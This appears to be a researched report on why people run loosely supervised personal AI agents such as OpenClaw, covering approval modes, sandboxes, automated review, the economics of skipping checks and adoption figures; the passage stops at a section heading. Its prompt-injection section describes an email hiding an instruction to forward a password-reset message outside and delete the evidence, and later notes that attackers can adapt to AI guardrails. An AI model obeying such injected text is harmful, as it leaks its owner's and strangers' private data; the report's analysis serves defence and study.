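# Why people adopt loosely supervised personal AI agents instead of enterprise deployments and restricted consumer assistants

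## Three kinds of AI agent and how each is supervised

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can act as well as answer. A chatbot can suggest how to sort an overfull inbox, but an agent can log in, read the messages, archive the newsletters, write replies and send them. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action. This loop repeats until the job is done or someone stops it. One request can set off a long chain of actions, and the person who made it may not be watching when most of them happen.

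Oversight here means any arrangement that lets a person or system see, limit, approve or stop what an agent does. Who oversees an agent depends on the kind of product. A personal agent works for one person and acts on their files, accounts and messages, often while they are away. An enterprise deployment is an agent that an organisation has approved, limits by policy, logs and administers centrally. A consumer assistant is a mass-market product whose maker decides what it may do and when it must ask the user first.

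Since early 2026, many people have started using personal agents that run with little human review, while employers have banned them or tested them slowly. The best-known personal agent is OpenClaw, a free open-source program, and most of the debate about why people accept so little supervision is about OpenClaw and its users.

### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, a developer who had already spent 13 years building a company, wrote the first version of OpenClaw as a weekend project. He recalled in the post announcing that name that the project began as "WhatsApp Relay". By November 2025 it was called Clawd, or Clawdbot, a pun on Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider the name. According to OpenClaw's own history, the project became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw on 30 January, by which time it was already very popular.

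Two weeks later Steinberger went to work for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised that OpenClaw would be housed in a foundation as an open-source project, with OpenAI's continuing support. On his blog, steipete, Steinberger wrote that he now wanted to build "an agent that even my mum can use", and that this would take a lot more thought about safety. The foundation now exists as an American non-profit. OpenClaw's announcement stresses the foundation's independence, but Steinberger, an OpenAI employee, still makes the technical decisions, and OpenAI is a major donor.

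The program runs on a laptop, home server or rented server that the user chooses. The user talks to it through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack or another chat app. It keeps its long-term memory in plain text files, so something the user mentioned weeks ago can affect what it does today. A timer that OpenClaw calls the heartbeat also runs the model every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some Anthropic logins), even if nobody has sent it a message.

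Users extend the agent with skills, which are small packages of instructions, scripts and reference files for a repeated task. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, mentions skills for organising files and managing email, and also for trading on financial markets and automating one's dating. Users can write skills themselves or download them from ClawHub, the project's public directory, or from strangers. They also choose the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, a guide for chief information security officers, notes that OpenClaw works with commercial models in the cloud and with models that run entirely on the user's own machine. (With a cloud model, whatever the agent reads still goes to the model's provider, so "runs on your machine" is a weaker privacy promise than it sounds.)

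### Forms of oversight

Some oversight is in place before a run begins. A standing limit is a boundary that applies even when the user isn't watching, such as a blocked folder or a rule that nothing is sent without review. OpenClaw turns on a few of these by default. According to its *Security* page, a stranger who messages the agent on most chat channels gets a pairing code instead of an answer, and the agent responds only in group chats on an approved list. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. OpenClaw's sandbox is optional, and without it the agent's tools run directly on the user's computer. OpenClaw's developers acknowledge that the sandbox is an imperfect boundary but say it still helps "when the model does something dumb".

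Other forms of supervision work during the run. An approval prompt is a request for the user to allow or refuse one specific action. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, Manual mode requires approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to the company's *Choose a permission mode*. Auto-approve is any setting under which actions run without such a prompt. Bypass mode, which programmers call YOLO ("you only live once"), is the form of auto-approve that switches off all permission checks. In practice, products can keep some limits even in this mode. Claude Code, for example, still enforces rules the user has set to forbid a particular tool.

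In automated review, a second model or classifier judges each action in the user's place and blocks the risky ones. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, a post announcing the feature, describes the steps. A command that matches the user's list of permitted commands runs immediately. For any other command, the program sends the reviewing model the command, its arguments, the folder it would run in and a few other facts. The reviewer can approve a low-risk command for a single run. If the command is ambiguous or riskier, or if the reviewer times out, the program asks a human. According to the current documentation, the reviewer can also approve medium-risk commands.

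Finally, a record (a log or trace) lets the user check afterwards what the agent did. It does not prevent problems by itself, but without it the user may never learn that something went wrong.

### What OpenClaw asks by default

OpenClaw's current documentation describes elaborate approval gates, but they are open by default. Some critics have come close to describing the program as an agent with no oversight. *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026), a warning from Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, listed an absence of "privilege boundaries or approval gates" among the program's faults.

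OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* page sets out five modes for commands on the user's computer:

| Mode | What happens to a command |
|---|---|
| deny | OpenClaw blocks it |
| allowlist | It runs only if it is on the user's list |
| ask | It runs if listed; otherwise the user gets an approval prompt |
| auto | It runs if listed; otherwise a reviewing model decides or passes it to the user |
| full | It runs without an ordinary approval prompt |

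On the user's own machine, the default amounts to the last row, while inside a sandbox it is the first row. If the user turns prompts on but cannot be reached when one comes up, the command does not run unless the user has configured a different fallback.

OpenClaw's developers defend the no-prompt default as "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". They designed the program for a single trusted operator, and they reason that an agent acting for its owner needs no more permission than the owner would. This addresses the danger of somebody else giving the agent orders well, but it does much less to address the agent misunderstanding its owner or being fooled by text. The developers also do not seem fully settled on the default. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* page recommends auto for coding agents, while the post that introduced auto explicitly left the default unchanged.

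These settings govern commands, so they cover an email only if the agent sends it by running a command on the computer. When a mail skill works this way, the default settings let the command run without the user's approval.

### One inbox, three products

Suppose a user wants OpenClaw to keep her inbox clear. She gives it access to the mailbox and writes a task into the file that the agent reads at each heartbeat. *HEARTBEAT.md Example*, from a community guide by digitalknk, includes a similar task, which tells the agent to check every 30 minutes for urgent unread messages from approved senders and alert the owner only if something needs doing. Written this way, the restriction to approved senders is a request to the model, and nothing in the task itself enforces it. Once the task is set up, the agent reads and sorts mail without asking. The owner is the only person who can see what it does,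 approve it or stop it. She can choose to receive approval prompts, and OpenClaw can send them to her phone through Telegram or iMessage when she is away from her desk.

In an enterprise deployment, the organisation makes most of the decisions about the agent before an employee uses it. Walt Powell, a security adviser at the IT services company CDW, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, describes platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio as inheriting their guardrails. The company directory identifies each user, logs go to central monitoring, and the organisation curates the connectors, which are the links to outside services. An administrator therefore decides whether the agent may access email and can withdraw that access later, and security staff can check afterwards what it did. The employee has little say over these limits. An enterprise agent could send a hundred emails without asking anyone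 for approval and still be far more closely supervised than OpenClaw, because someone other than its user has set its limits and keeps the logs.

Consumer assistants ask for the user's approval at least some of the time. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial products in May and June 2026. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, the user had to explicitly approve every action that came under a permission, and the researchers found no way to turn this off or approve anything in advance. Clearing an inbox this way would take many clicks. But in ChatGPT's agent mode, where the model operates a browser on a remote computer, they could not set any permissions for the browser, and the agent opened Gmail without asking.

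Claude's chat app fell in between. It offers three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". Claude created an email draft without asking even when "Needs approval" was selected. The only trace Michael and Roesner found was a tag in the browser's developer console, which ordinary users are unlikely to check. A draft is much less serious than a sent message, and the two researchers were observing products that change monthly, so these particular behaviours may already be gone. But across all five products, they report a pattern of frequent prompts or opaque automation, with little in between, which fits a complaint discussed later in this report.

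Of the three kinds of agent, the personal agent comes with the fewest checks in force but gives its user the most control over them. An OpenClaw user who reads the manual can choose among five modes, edit the list of permitted commands and pick the reviewing model. A user of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, could not revoke access to a folder during a session after granting it.

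### Prompt injection and the three-part risk

Letting an agent manage an inbox unsupervised is risky because anyone can send it text. Suppose a message contains, below the greeting, an instruction to forward the latest password-reset email to an outside address and then delete the evidence. A person would recognize the fraud, but an agent may comply. This is prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text hidden in a page, message or file for instructions. It works because the model receives both the owner's request and the email as text, and has no dependable way to tell which parts carry authority. When introducing OpenClaw, Steinberger called prompt injection an unsolved problem for the whole industry. The pairing codes do not prevent it, because they only control who may give the agent orders over chat, and the attacker's instructions arrive in a message the agent opens for its owner.

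How much harm a prompt injection can cause depends on what else the agent can do. Simon Willison, a programmer and writer, argued in 2025 that three capabilities are dangerous in combination, which he called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. Stealing data by prompt injection takes all three, because the attacker needs untrusted content to carry the instructions, private data to steal, and a channel to send it out. So an agent that can read mail and draft replies but cannot send anything is much safer than one that can also send, provided it has no other route out. This limit works even when nobody is monitoring the agent. It does not prevent every kind of harm, since an injected instruction to delete files needs no outside channel.

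An agent that clears an inbox needs all three capabilities. Palo Alto Networks would add a fourth, persistent memory. Instructions hidden in a forwarded "Good morning" message could stay in the agent's memory and take effect a week later, when nobody would connect them to the message. The firm's scenario is hypothetical, but the mechanism follows directly from how the memory works.

Some forms of oversight protect against prompt injection better than others. An approval prompt stops the theft if the user reads it carefully. A reviewing model may also stop it, but Michael and Roesner point out that attackers can adapt to AI guardrails. A sandbox keeps the agent away from the rest of the computer, but it doesn't protect email if the mailbox is also inside the sandbox.

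### Do users want less oversight?

People install OpenClaw largely for the features that make it dangerous. *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) quotes two security experts who explain its appeal differently. Ben Seri of the security company Zafran attributes it to the lack of restrictions: "The only rule is that it has no rules." Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, says that the more access people give these systems, the more "fun and interesting" they become, and the more dangerous. In his explanation, users like what the agent can do with their accounts and files.

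Neither man was reporting what users had told him, and the fact that people run OpenClaw doesn't show which of them is right. Someone who never opened the settings runs it without approval prompts, whether or not they would have chosen to. Users also get an agent that works while they sleep, answers on WhatsApp, remembers, takes any model and rarely asks for approval, so it is unclear which of these features they wanted. If they wanted the absence of checks, a safer product will lose them roughly in proportion to how safe it is. But if they put up with weak oversight to get the rest, an agent with the same reach and better limits could win them over.

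## Economic reasons to skip oversight

Security researchers and economists had reasons to expect this behaviour years before OpenClaw existed. They weigh the time and usefulness a user loses to oversight against what the user gets back. On this view, people will predictably skip checks that interrupt them, though the prediction is much weaker for checks that don't.

### Why agents beat advisers

In 2016 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen published *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply to a safety proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which proposes a route and leaves the driving to a person. A person would approve and carry out every action, so the system couldn't do anything people hadn't agreed to. Gwern expects these systems to lose to ones that act on their own.

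One reason to skip oversight is speed. By Amdahl's law in computing, speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Gwern gives the example of a trading algorithm with a human overseer who accounts for half the delay in each decision. However fast the algorithm becomes, the whole process can never run more than twice as fast. Similarly, if an inbox agent takes two seconds to deal with an email and its owner takes ten to approve the action, a model twice as fast saves one second out of twelve, while removing the approval step saves ten. If the owner is asleep, the action waits hours for approval.

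*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users on Anthropic's team and enterprise plans who let a classifier review actions in their place ship about 25% more pull requests (code changes submitted for merging). The comparison comes from the vendor, and the busiest programmers may be the ones who turned the feature on.

Gwern also doubts that the person in the loop adds much safety. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, the human partner once improved the play. But by around 2007, players increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People who mostly approve a machine's choices also lose the skill to judge them.

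Another argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose what to look at, run tests and learn from the results. An agent can always decline to act, so in principle it can do at least as well as an adviser. Personal agents, for example, give better answers when they can search their owner's files.

Gwern concludes that "autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market want", since people want to be at their destination and good directions are only a substitute for being there. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same reason why AI companies are trying to build agents. Gwern acknowledges that law, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing at once could slow or even stop adoption.

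But people can want an agent without wanting it to be unsupervised. Speed is a reason to skip approval prompts, because they make the agent wait for a person, but it isn't a reason to skip blocked folders, logs or a second model that responds in a moment.

### Herley's rule for security advice

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) explains why a sensible person might refuse a check even when it works. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that users were right to reject most security advice about passwords, suspicious web addresses and browser warnings, because following it burdened them more than the attacks did. Security experts usually put this neglect down to laziness or ignorance.

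Suppose an attack harms a fraction *p* of users each year and costs each victim *H*. Advice that lowers the chance of becoming a victim by Δ*p* is worth Δ*p* × *H* to the average user. Experts tend to recommend anything that reduces risk at all. Herley sets a higher bar:

cost of following the advice < Δ*p* × *H*

Very little security advice saves users more time than it takes to follow. Herley estimated that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year and that each victim spent ten hours on the clean-up, an average of 2.22 minutes per user per year. A user who inspects web addresses for a minute a day spends 365 minutes a year, 164 times the average loss to phishing. Even advice that eliminated phishing would have to take less than 0.36 seconds a day to save users time.

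Users may not bear the loss themselves. Herley noted that American banks refunded nearly all fraudulent transfers, and federal rules capped a customer's liability at $50 if the customer reported the loss within two days. This protection covers personal agents poorly. A bank won't restore deleted photos, and it may well dispute that a payment made by the customer's own agent was unauthorised.

Browser warnings about invalid security certificates resemble approval prompts more closely. Herley found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved a user from harm, partly because phishing sites avoided certificates and so never triggered one. Users saw only false alarms. Most approval prompts are also about harmless actions, so people learn to expect false alarms from them too. Unlike the certificate warnings, though, a properly placed approval prompt does appear when an agent attempts something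 dangerous.

Herley goes further and claims that users understand risk better than experts do. Experts talk about the worst case, which for phishing was about 270 times as bad as the average outcome, while users respond to the average. If he is right, people who run agents without checks may have judged the danger well. But he also uses people's behaviour to judge whether the benefits of a precaution outweigh its costs, which comes close to assuming that whatever they do is rational. Experience is also a poor guide to rare events. If one session in 1,000 goes badly wrong, about 90% of users will get through their first 100 sessions without seeing it happen, so the risk will look like zero to them.

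### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a user whose time is worth $60 an hour spends ten seconds on each of 50 approval prompts in a session, which takes 500 seconds and costs $8.33. One session in 1,000 contains a dangerous action. The user catches 13.6% of dangerous actions and automated review catches 89%, the rates in an experiment that Anthropic reported.

| Loss if the action goes through | User's expected loss per session | Saved by manual review | Cost of manual review | Saved by automated review |
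|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000, all borne by the user | $10 | $1.36 | $8.33 | $8.90 |
| $100,000, all borne by the user | $100 | $13.60 | $8.33 | $89.00 |
| $100,000, half borne by others | $50 | $6.80 | $8.33 | $44.50 |

With $10,000 at stake, the user spends $8.33 on review to save $1.36. To break even, she would have to catch 83% of dangerous actions, or keep the same catch rate while spending only 1.6 seconds on each prompt, which leaves little time to read it.

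Manual review is worth its cost once the possible loss reaches about $61,000, as it does in the second row. This estimate may overstate the value of review, because people scrutinize prompts less as they see more of them. At the rate of about 5% that Anthropic found after 50 or more prompts, review saves only $5 on a possible loss of $100,000.

Automated review cuts the smaller expected loss by $8.90 per session and takes none of the user's time, though it uses some computing and will sometimes block a harmless action. As Willison pointed out, it also misses 11% of dangerous actions, which leaves an expected loss of $1.10 per session. If the user also checked everything by hand and caught 13.6% of what remained, she would save another 15 cents but use $8.33 worth of her time.

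These results depend heavily on how often dangerous actions are assumed to occur. If they occurred in one session in 100, manual review would save $13.60 on the $10,000 loss and would be worth the trouble. The calculation also uses averages, but someone who would be ruined by a $100,000 loss has good reason to pay more than the average to avoid it, as people do when they buy insurance. It also leaves out the time an agent sits idle waiting for an answer, which counts against manual review.

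Asking for approval less often would also change the result. If software could pick out the eight riskiest actions, and these always included the dangerous one, reviewing them would cost $1.33 and save $1.36. The example therefore shows only that asking about every action is a bad use of human review, not that review is worthless.

### Costs that fall on other people

In the last row of the table, manual review costs $8.33 and prevents $13.60 of expected harm, so its total benefit exceeds its cost. But the user gets only $6.80 of that benefit, which is less than the review costs, and so skips it. Economists call the other $6.80 of harm an external cost because it falls on people who had no part in the decision. An inbox agent creates many such costs because a mailbox is full of other people's letters, addresses and secrets.

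*Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, made external costs central to the economics of security. Anderson argued that trouble follows when the party able to protect a system isn't the one who suffers if it fails. One of his examples was cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks spent less on security and got better results.

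He also borrowed the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer owner might happily pay $100 for software that protects her machine, but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers from using her machine against Amazon. *Information Security Economics*, a later survey, compares the owner of an insecure computer to someone burning a coal fire, and mentions a proposal for tradable vulnerability credits modeled on carbon credits.

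The same reasoning helps explain why employers are slower than individuals to adopt these agents. An employee who connects an unapproved agent to work files keeps the time it saves, while the company bears much of the possible loss. The security officer who has to approve the agent gets little of the saved time and most of the blame for any loss. Anderson noticed that managers often buy products they know to be inferior from big-name suppliers to reduce their chance of being fired when something goes wrong.

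Informing users better won't remove the external cost. Even a user who fully understands the risk will ignore the part that falls on strangers, unless the law makes her pay for it or the safer agent costs her nothing extra.

### Security that buyers cannot see

Even people willing to pay for safety may not be able to tell which agent is safe. *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof's paper on used cars, provides the standard model of this problem. In Anderson's version, 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which, but buyers don't. Buyers who think they have an even chance of getting a good car will offer $2,000. At that price no owner of a good car will sell, so only bad ones remain on the market. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

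Agents partly fit this model. Anyone can see within an hour whether an agent answers on WhatsApp and clears the inbox, but very few people can tell whether it would resist a malicious email. A developer who spends six months on that problem may therefore have nothing visible to show for it. OpenClaw is free, so the price mechanism doesn't apply directly, but developers still compete for users and volunteers' time. OpenClaw's code is also open to inspection, though this only helps people who can read it.

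*Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a post on the blog Financial Cryptography, objected that sellers of security know as little as buyers. It cited a commissioned survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, regardless of how many incidents it had suffered. The objection seems to apply to prompt injection, for which no developer has a complete defence. This leaves buyers worse off, because a seller who doesn't know how safe a product is can't credibly tell them.

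Independent testing is the usual remedy, but Anderson warned that it fails when the vendor pays, because the vendor can choose the easiest examiner. That is a reason for some caution about the catch rates in the worked example, since Anthropic commissioned the experiment and sells the product that did well in it.

### Costs now, benefits later

In Herley's account, users weigh costs and benefits correctly. Alessandro Acquisti, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Privacy in Electronic Commerce and the Economics of Immediate Gratification* that it is unrealistic to expect this of people deciding about their privacy, and that models of self-control problems describe their decisions better. People with present bias give extra weight to whatever happens now, so they put off precautions they consider worthwhile.

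A common way to model this is to multiply all future benefits by a number β between 0 and 1. In the second row of the table, manual review costs $8.33 today and saves $13.60 later. A user with a β of 0.6 values the saving at $8.16 and skips the check. She would put off setting up a sandbox for the same reason, intending to do it at the weekend.

*Losses, Gains, and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Acquisti and Grossklags, 2003) describes the gap this theory is meant to explain. Most people say in surveys that they care about the security of their personal information and would act to protect it, but very few do so in experiments, even when it takes little effort or money. Present bias would produce this gap, but so would people overstating their concern in surveys. Acquisti and Grossklags (2005) list other possible causes, including social norms and people's poor predictions of their own future preferences.

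The best product design depends on which explanation is right. A user who has decided, by Herley's reasoning, that oversight isn't worth the effort doesn't regret skipping it and doesn't need a reminder. A present-biased user might welcome a standing limit that someone else had already switched on, because she wouldn't have to do anything when she is impatient.

### The alignment tax from the user's side

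AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for whatever people give up by choosing an AI system that reliably does what they intend over one that doesn't. They usually apply it to developers, who may have to do extra research, use more computing or accept lower performance. Users of agents face an alignment tax too. Anderson described something very similar in Microsoft's early Windows systems, where mandatory security "would subtract value" by making life harder for application developers. A strict agent could likewise discourage people from writing skills for it.

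Forms of oversight differ in the effort they require from the user. Approval prompts require attention on every run. A sandbox requires little attention once it works, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability has to be configured. Switching off all permission checks takes no effort up front, but Anthropic considers it unsafe in most situations. Keeping a record takes almost no effort until someone has to read it.

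With external costs and present bias added, Herley's rule becomes:

cost to the user < β × *s* × Δ*p* × *H*

Here *s* is the share of the loss that falls on the user, and Δ*p* is the reduction in risk she believes she is getting, which may be far from the true reduction if she can't judge the product. Each factor can shrink the benefit she sees. For the $100,000 loss, if half of it falls on others and β is 0.6, the $13.60 benefit of manual review shrinks to $4.08. To win her over, a check would have to take very little time, effort or money, and ideally she would never notice it.

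### Why poorly controlled AI may fail in the market

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect markets to favour well-controlled AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They cite self-driving cars as an example. Waymo deployed cautiously and leads the industry, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these outcomes, though regulators also contributed because they could revoke a licence.

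"AI as Normal Technology" agrees with Gwern that requiring a human to approve every action works poorly, arguing that the human either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor. It favors the many forms of control between that and leaving every safety decision to the AI, including audits, monitoring, automatic stops, reversible actions, and access to no more than the job requires. Because the paper and Gwern hold very different views of AI's future, their agreement that constant prompting works poorly is the safest conclusion to draw from the debate.

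Their market argument is strongest when errors are frequent, easy to trace and expensive for whoever chose the system. Enterprise deployments come fairly close to meeting these conditions. A company that lets an agent send wrong invoices hears from its customers, pays for the mistake and has staff who can find the cause. The argument also covers the everyday mistakes of personal agents, because someone whose agent keeps archiving the wrong messages will probably uninstall it.

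Market pressure works badly for rare leaks of someone else's data, as Narayanan and Kapoor largely concede. They expect markets to fail when companies can push the costs of poor safety onto others, or when consumers can't assess a product. Their example is social media, where tracing a harm to a recommendation algorithm is much harder than tracing a car crash to the car's manufacturer. A password stolen through a hidden instruction in an email and used three months later seems closer to the social media case.

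They also expect a system to succeed at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. A careful organisation buys software this way, but a person at home can install OpenClaw and give it access to their whole mailbox on the first evening.

### Six rival explanations

The theory makes unsupervised use unsurprising, but users could have several motives for it. Their motive affects how they are likely to respond when the product or their circumstances change.

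| Explanation | Why people use loosely supervised agents | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The agent can reach their accounts, remember and work while they are away | They will switch to a safer agent with the same reach, and reject a weaker one even if it never prompts |
| Saved attention | They don't want interruptions | They will turn off prompts more often as prompts multiply, but keep limits and automated review that run silently |
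| Misjudged risk | They underestimate the chance or size of a loss | They will add checks after an incident or clear information, and experts will be more careful than novices |
| No approved alternative | Their employer bans agents or takes months to approve one | Unapproved use will cluster in such workplaces and fall when a comparable approved tool arrives |
| Ownership and choice of model | They want to control the software, the data and the model | They will refuse an equally capable hosted product, but accept strict limits that they set themselves |
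| Novelty | They are curious, or everyone is talking about it | Use will surge and fade within weeks, with few routine tasks left running |

Several of these reasons can apply to the same person, and none requires wanting no oversight for its own sake. Wanting ownership comes closest, but people with that motive object to oversight by somebody else. A user who wanted no checks at all would switch off automated review even if it were free, silent and almost never wrong, and that choice would be hard to explain any other way.

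Misjudged risk is easy to confuse with external costs because both lead people to take risks that look reckless from outside. But only people who have misjudged the risk to themselves will change course when they learn the facts. If security professionals also run agents without approval prompts, and haven't sandboxed them, ignorance can't fully explain the behavior.

Capability and saved attention are the two hardest reasons to tell apart, because an agent that works overnight has nobody to ask for approval. Someone who values the overnight work and someone who hates prompts will both turn prompts off at night. An owner who turns them off only at night wants the work done, while one who also turns them off during the day, when she is at her desk and could answer in seconds, is bothered by the interruptions.

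## What adoption figures show

Novelty is the easiest of these explanations to check against public figures, because it predicts that use will surge and then fade within weeks. Checking this requires a count of regular OpenClaw users, which nobody seems to have. People can run the program without an account, so its developers have no customer list. Journalists and fans have used other numbers instead, some of which exaggerate its use enormously.

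### Stars, posts and downloads

The most quoted figure is OpenClaw's star count on GitHub, where developers share code. A star works as a bookmark, and Vindobona's *From Vienna to Silicon Valley* (2026) compares it to a "like". Owen's *OpenClaw's (Clawdbot) 150K Github Stars* reports more than 150,000 stars in early February 2026, about ten weeks after the first release. China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw's China frenzy* (2026) says the total had passed 247,000 by 9 March, more than Linux has. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of over 370,000 for August.

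People can star a program with one click without ever installing it, and few remove the star when they stop using the program, so the total keeps rising after use has peaked. The rate of new stars is more informative. It fell from about 19,000 a week between early February and early March to about 6,000 a week between early March and August.

People also talked about OpenClaw far more than they reported first-hand experience of it. Ma and colleagues collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from late January to late April that mentioned the program. Their classifier labeled only 17% of these as first-hand accounts of using it or trying to.

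Downloads come closer to measuring use. Owen reported 416,000 downloads in 30 days from npm, a public library of software packages. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, claimed "millions of installations" within a few days of the January surge, which is hard to reconcile with Owen's figure unless most people installed the program some other way. By early March, the Openclaw Newsletter reported 1.5 million npm downloads a week but only 4,425 installations in 30 days through Homebrew, another installation tool. That gap is suspiciously wide, although Homebrew users may be a small minority.

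One reason is that npm counts every download. Amplifying's *npm downloads* points out that one company's automated build system can fetch a package thousands of times. In early May 2026, daily downloads of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million for a week, then fell back. Updates inflate the count too. OpenClaw's developers released several a week, and each one a user installs adds a download. Machine Heart's *Can OpenClaw's Hype Survive After Downloads Halve and Daily Updates Spark Backlash?* (2026) reported a steep fall in downloads in the spring, but some of that fall could have come from users who kept the program and got tired of updating it.

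Download counts are easily mistaken for counts of people. The headline of ClawBeat's August article *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026) was based on 4.7 million downloads in one week.

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to each other, claimed 1.5 million agents in early 2026, an even more misleading number. The security company Wiz, which found the site's database exposed, counted about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Owners could register as many agents as they liked, so the number of agents is almost useless as a measure of demand. The number of owners doesn't show how many people used OpenClaw either, because people could run it without joining Moltbook.

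### Installations and model traffic

Two figures give a minimum for the number of real installations. China Innovation Watch reports that Tencent's cloud business alone had more than 100,000 OpenClaw users on its small rented servers by early March. Researchers had also found over 40,000 installations worldwide that were exposed to the internet, some of which may have been on those servers.

Higher estimates are much less reliable. The unsigned *OpenClaw / Claude Subscriber Research Brief* gives 500,000 installations and 3.2 million monthly users, and attributes both figures to the project's blog. That would mean more than six people per installation, which is odd for a program designed for a single operator. Hundreds of thousands of users at the peak seems a reasonable guess, but the true number could be higher.

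Model traffic is a better measure of how use has changed. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from apps to hundreds of AI models, publishes how many tokens (short chunks of text) each app consumes. In March 2026, its *App & Agent Rankings* (2026) listed OpenClaw first with 13.7 trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as the next app. OpenClaw's total rose to 18.6 trillion in early April and fell to 9.88 trillion by late April. In September, OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* page showed 4.65 trillion, a quarter of the early April total, and ranked the program eighth.

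Usage then recovered. A later version of the OpenRouter page, apparently from October, shows 13.6 trillion tokens in a month. Nearly half went through a single model, Step 5 Preview, possibly because a trial made it cheap or free. Without that model, the total was still 7.3 trillion, well above September's.

Public interest had cooled substantially since March, as Franzen (2026) notes in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, but a lot of activity remained. Novelty may explain much of the spring peak, but it explains the later traffic poorly.

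Token counts don't measure how many people use agents. Computer Weekly's *Why OpenClaw agents are the next big enterprise challenge* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had heard of one agent that used 50 million tokens in a day. About 9,000 agents running at that rate could have produced the whole October total. If the typical agent used 1 million a day, it would have taken about 450,000. The heartbeat also adds tokens without active users, because an agent its owner has forgotten still runs the model every half hour. OpenRouter's figures also exclude anyone who connects OpenClaw directly to a model company or runs a model at home.

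Other ways of counting fail because of how OpenClaw works. Similarweb ranks OpenClaw's Android companion app only 2,833rd among tools apps in the United States, but most of the app's features are optional for someone who talks to the agent on WhatsApp. Amplifying's *OpenClaw Foundation* tries to measure agents by the traces they leave in public code, but OpenClaw works under its owner's identity, so its output looks like the owner's. There also seem to be no retention figures for OpenClaw, which would be the most direct test of whether people keep using it after the first week.

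### The Chinese wave

In March 2026 OpenClaw became a craze in China, where people called running it "raising lobsters", after its mascot. China Innovation Watch describes booths outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, where the company's engineers installed the program on computers people brought. Nearly 1,000 people came, including a retired aviation engineer, a nine-year-old, and some who had flown in from Hangzhou the night before. Within weeks, five large cloud companies began offering one-click installation. On the shopping sites Taobao and Xianyu, freelancers charged 100 to 500 yuan (about $14 to $72) to install it remotely.

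Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the AI company MiniMax launched tools compatible with OpenClaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. Shenzhen's Longgang district drafted a policy offering subsidies of up to 2 million yuan ($289,000) for developing OpenClaw applications, while the central government warned state agencies against installing OpenClaw on office computers.

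People who travel across the country or pay a stranger to get OpenClaw clearly want something from it, but the crowds are poor evidence that they want an agent without checks. Someone who needs help installing it will probably run it with whatever settings the installer left. Many may also have come because others did.

Commercial promotion also increased the numbers. A cloud company that makes installation easy can sell the server the agent runs on and the model use that follows, so it gains even if the customer soon loses interest. The Longgang subsidy is less likely to have caused the rush, because the district published it only as a draft, for developers, when the craze was already under way. It could have encouraged companies to build more products, and it may have made the program look officially respectable.

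China Innovation Watch also gives OpenClaw's ability to work with old software as a reason for adopting it. Large Chinese companies run more than 150 separate computer systems on average, and about 60% of these are old ones that other software can't connect to. OpenClaw can still use them by looking at the screen and clicking buttons as a person would. Exporting a report this way can take three to five minutes, compared with about five seconds for a properly connected agent. A company would accept that delay only if it had no better way in, so this part of the demand comes from the need to reach these systems.

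### Consumer assistants that can act

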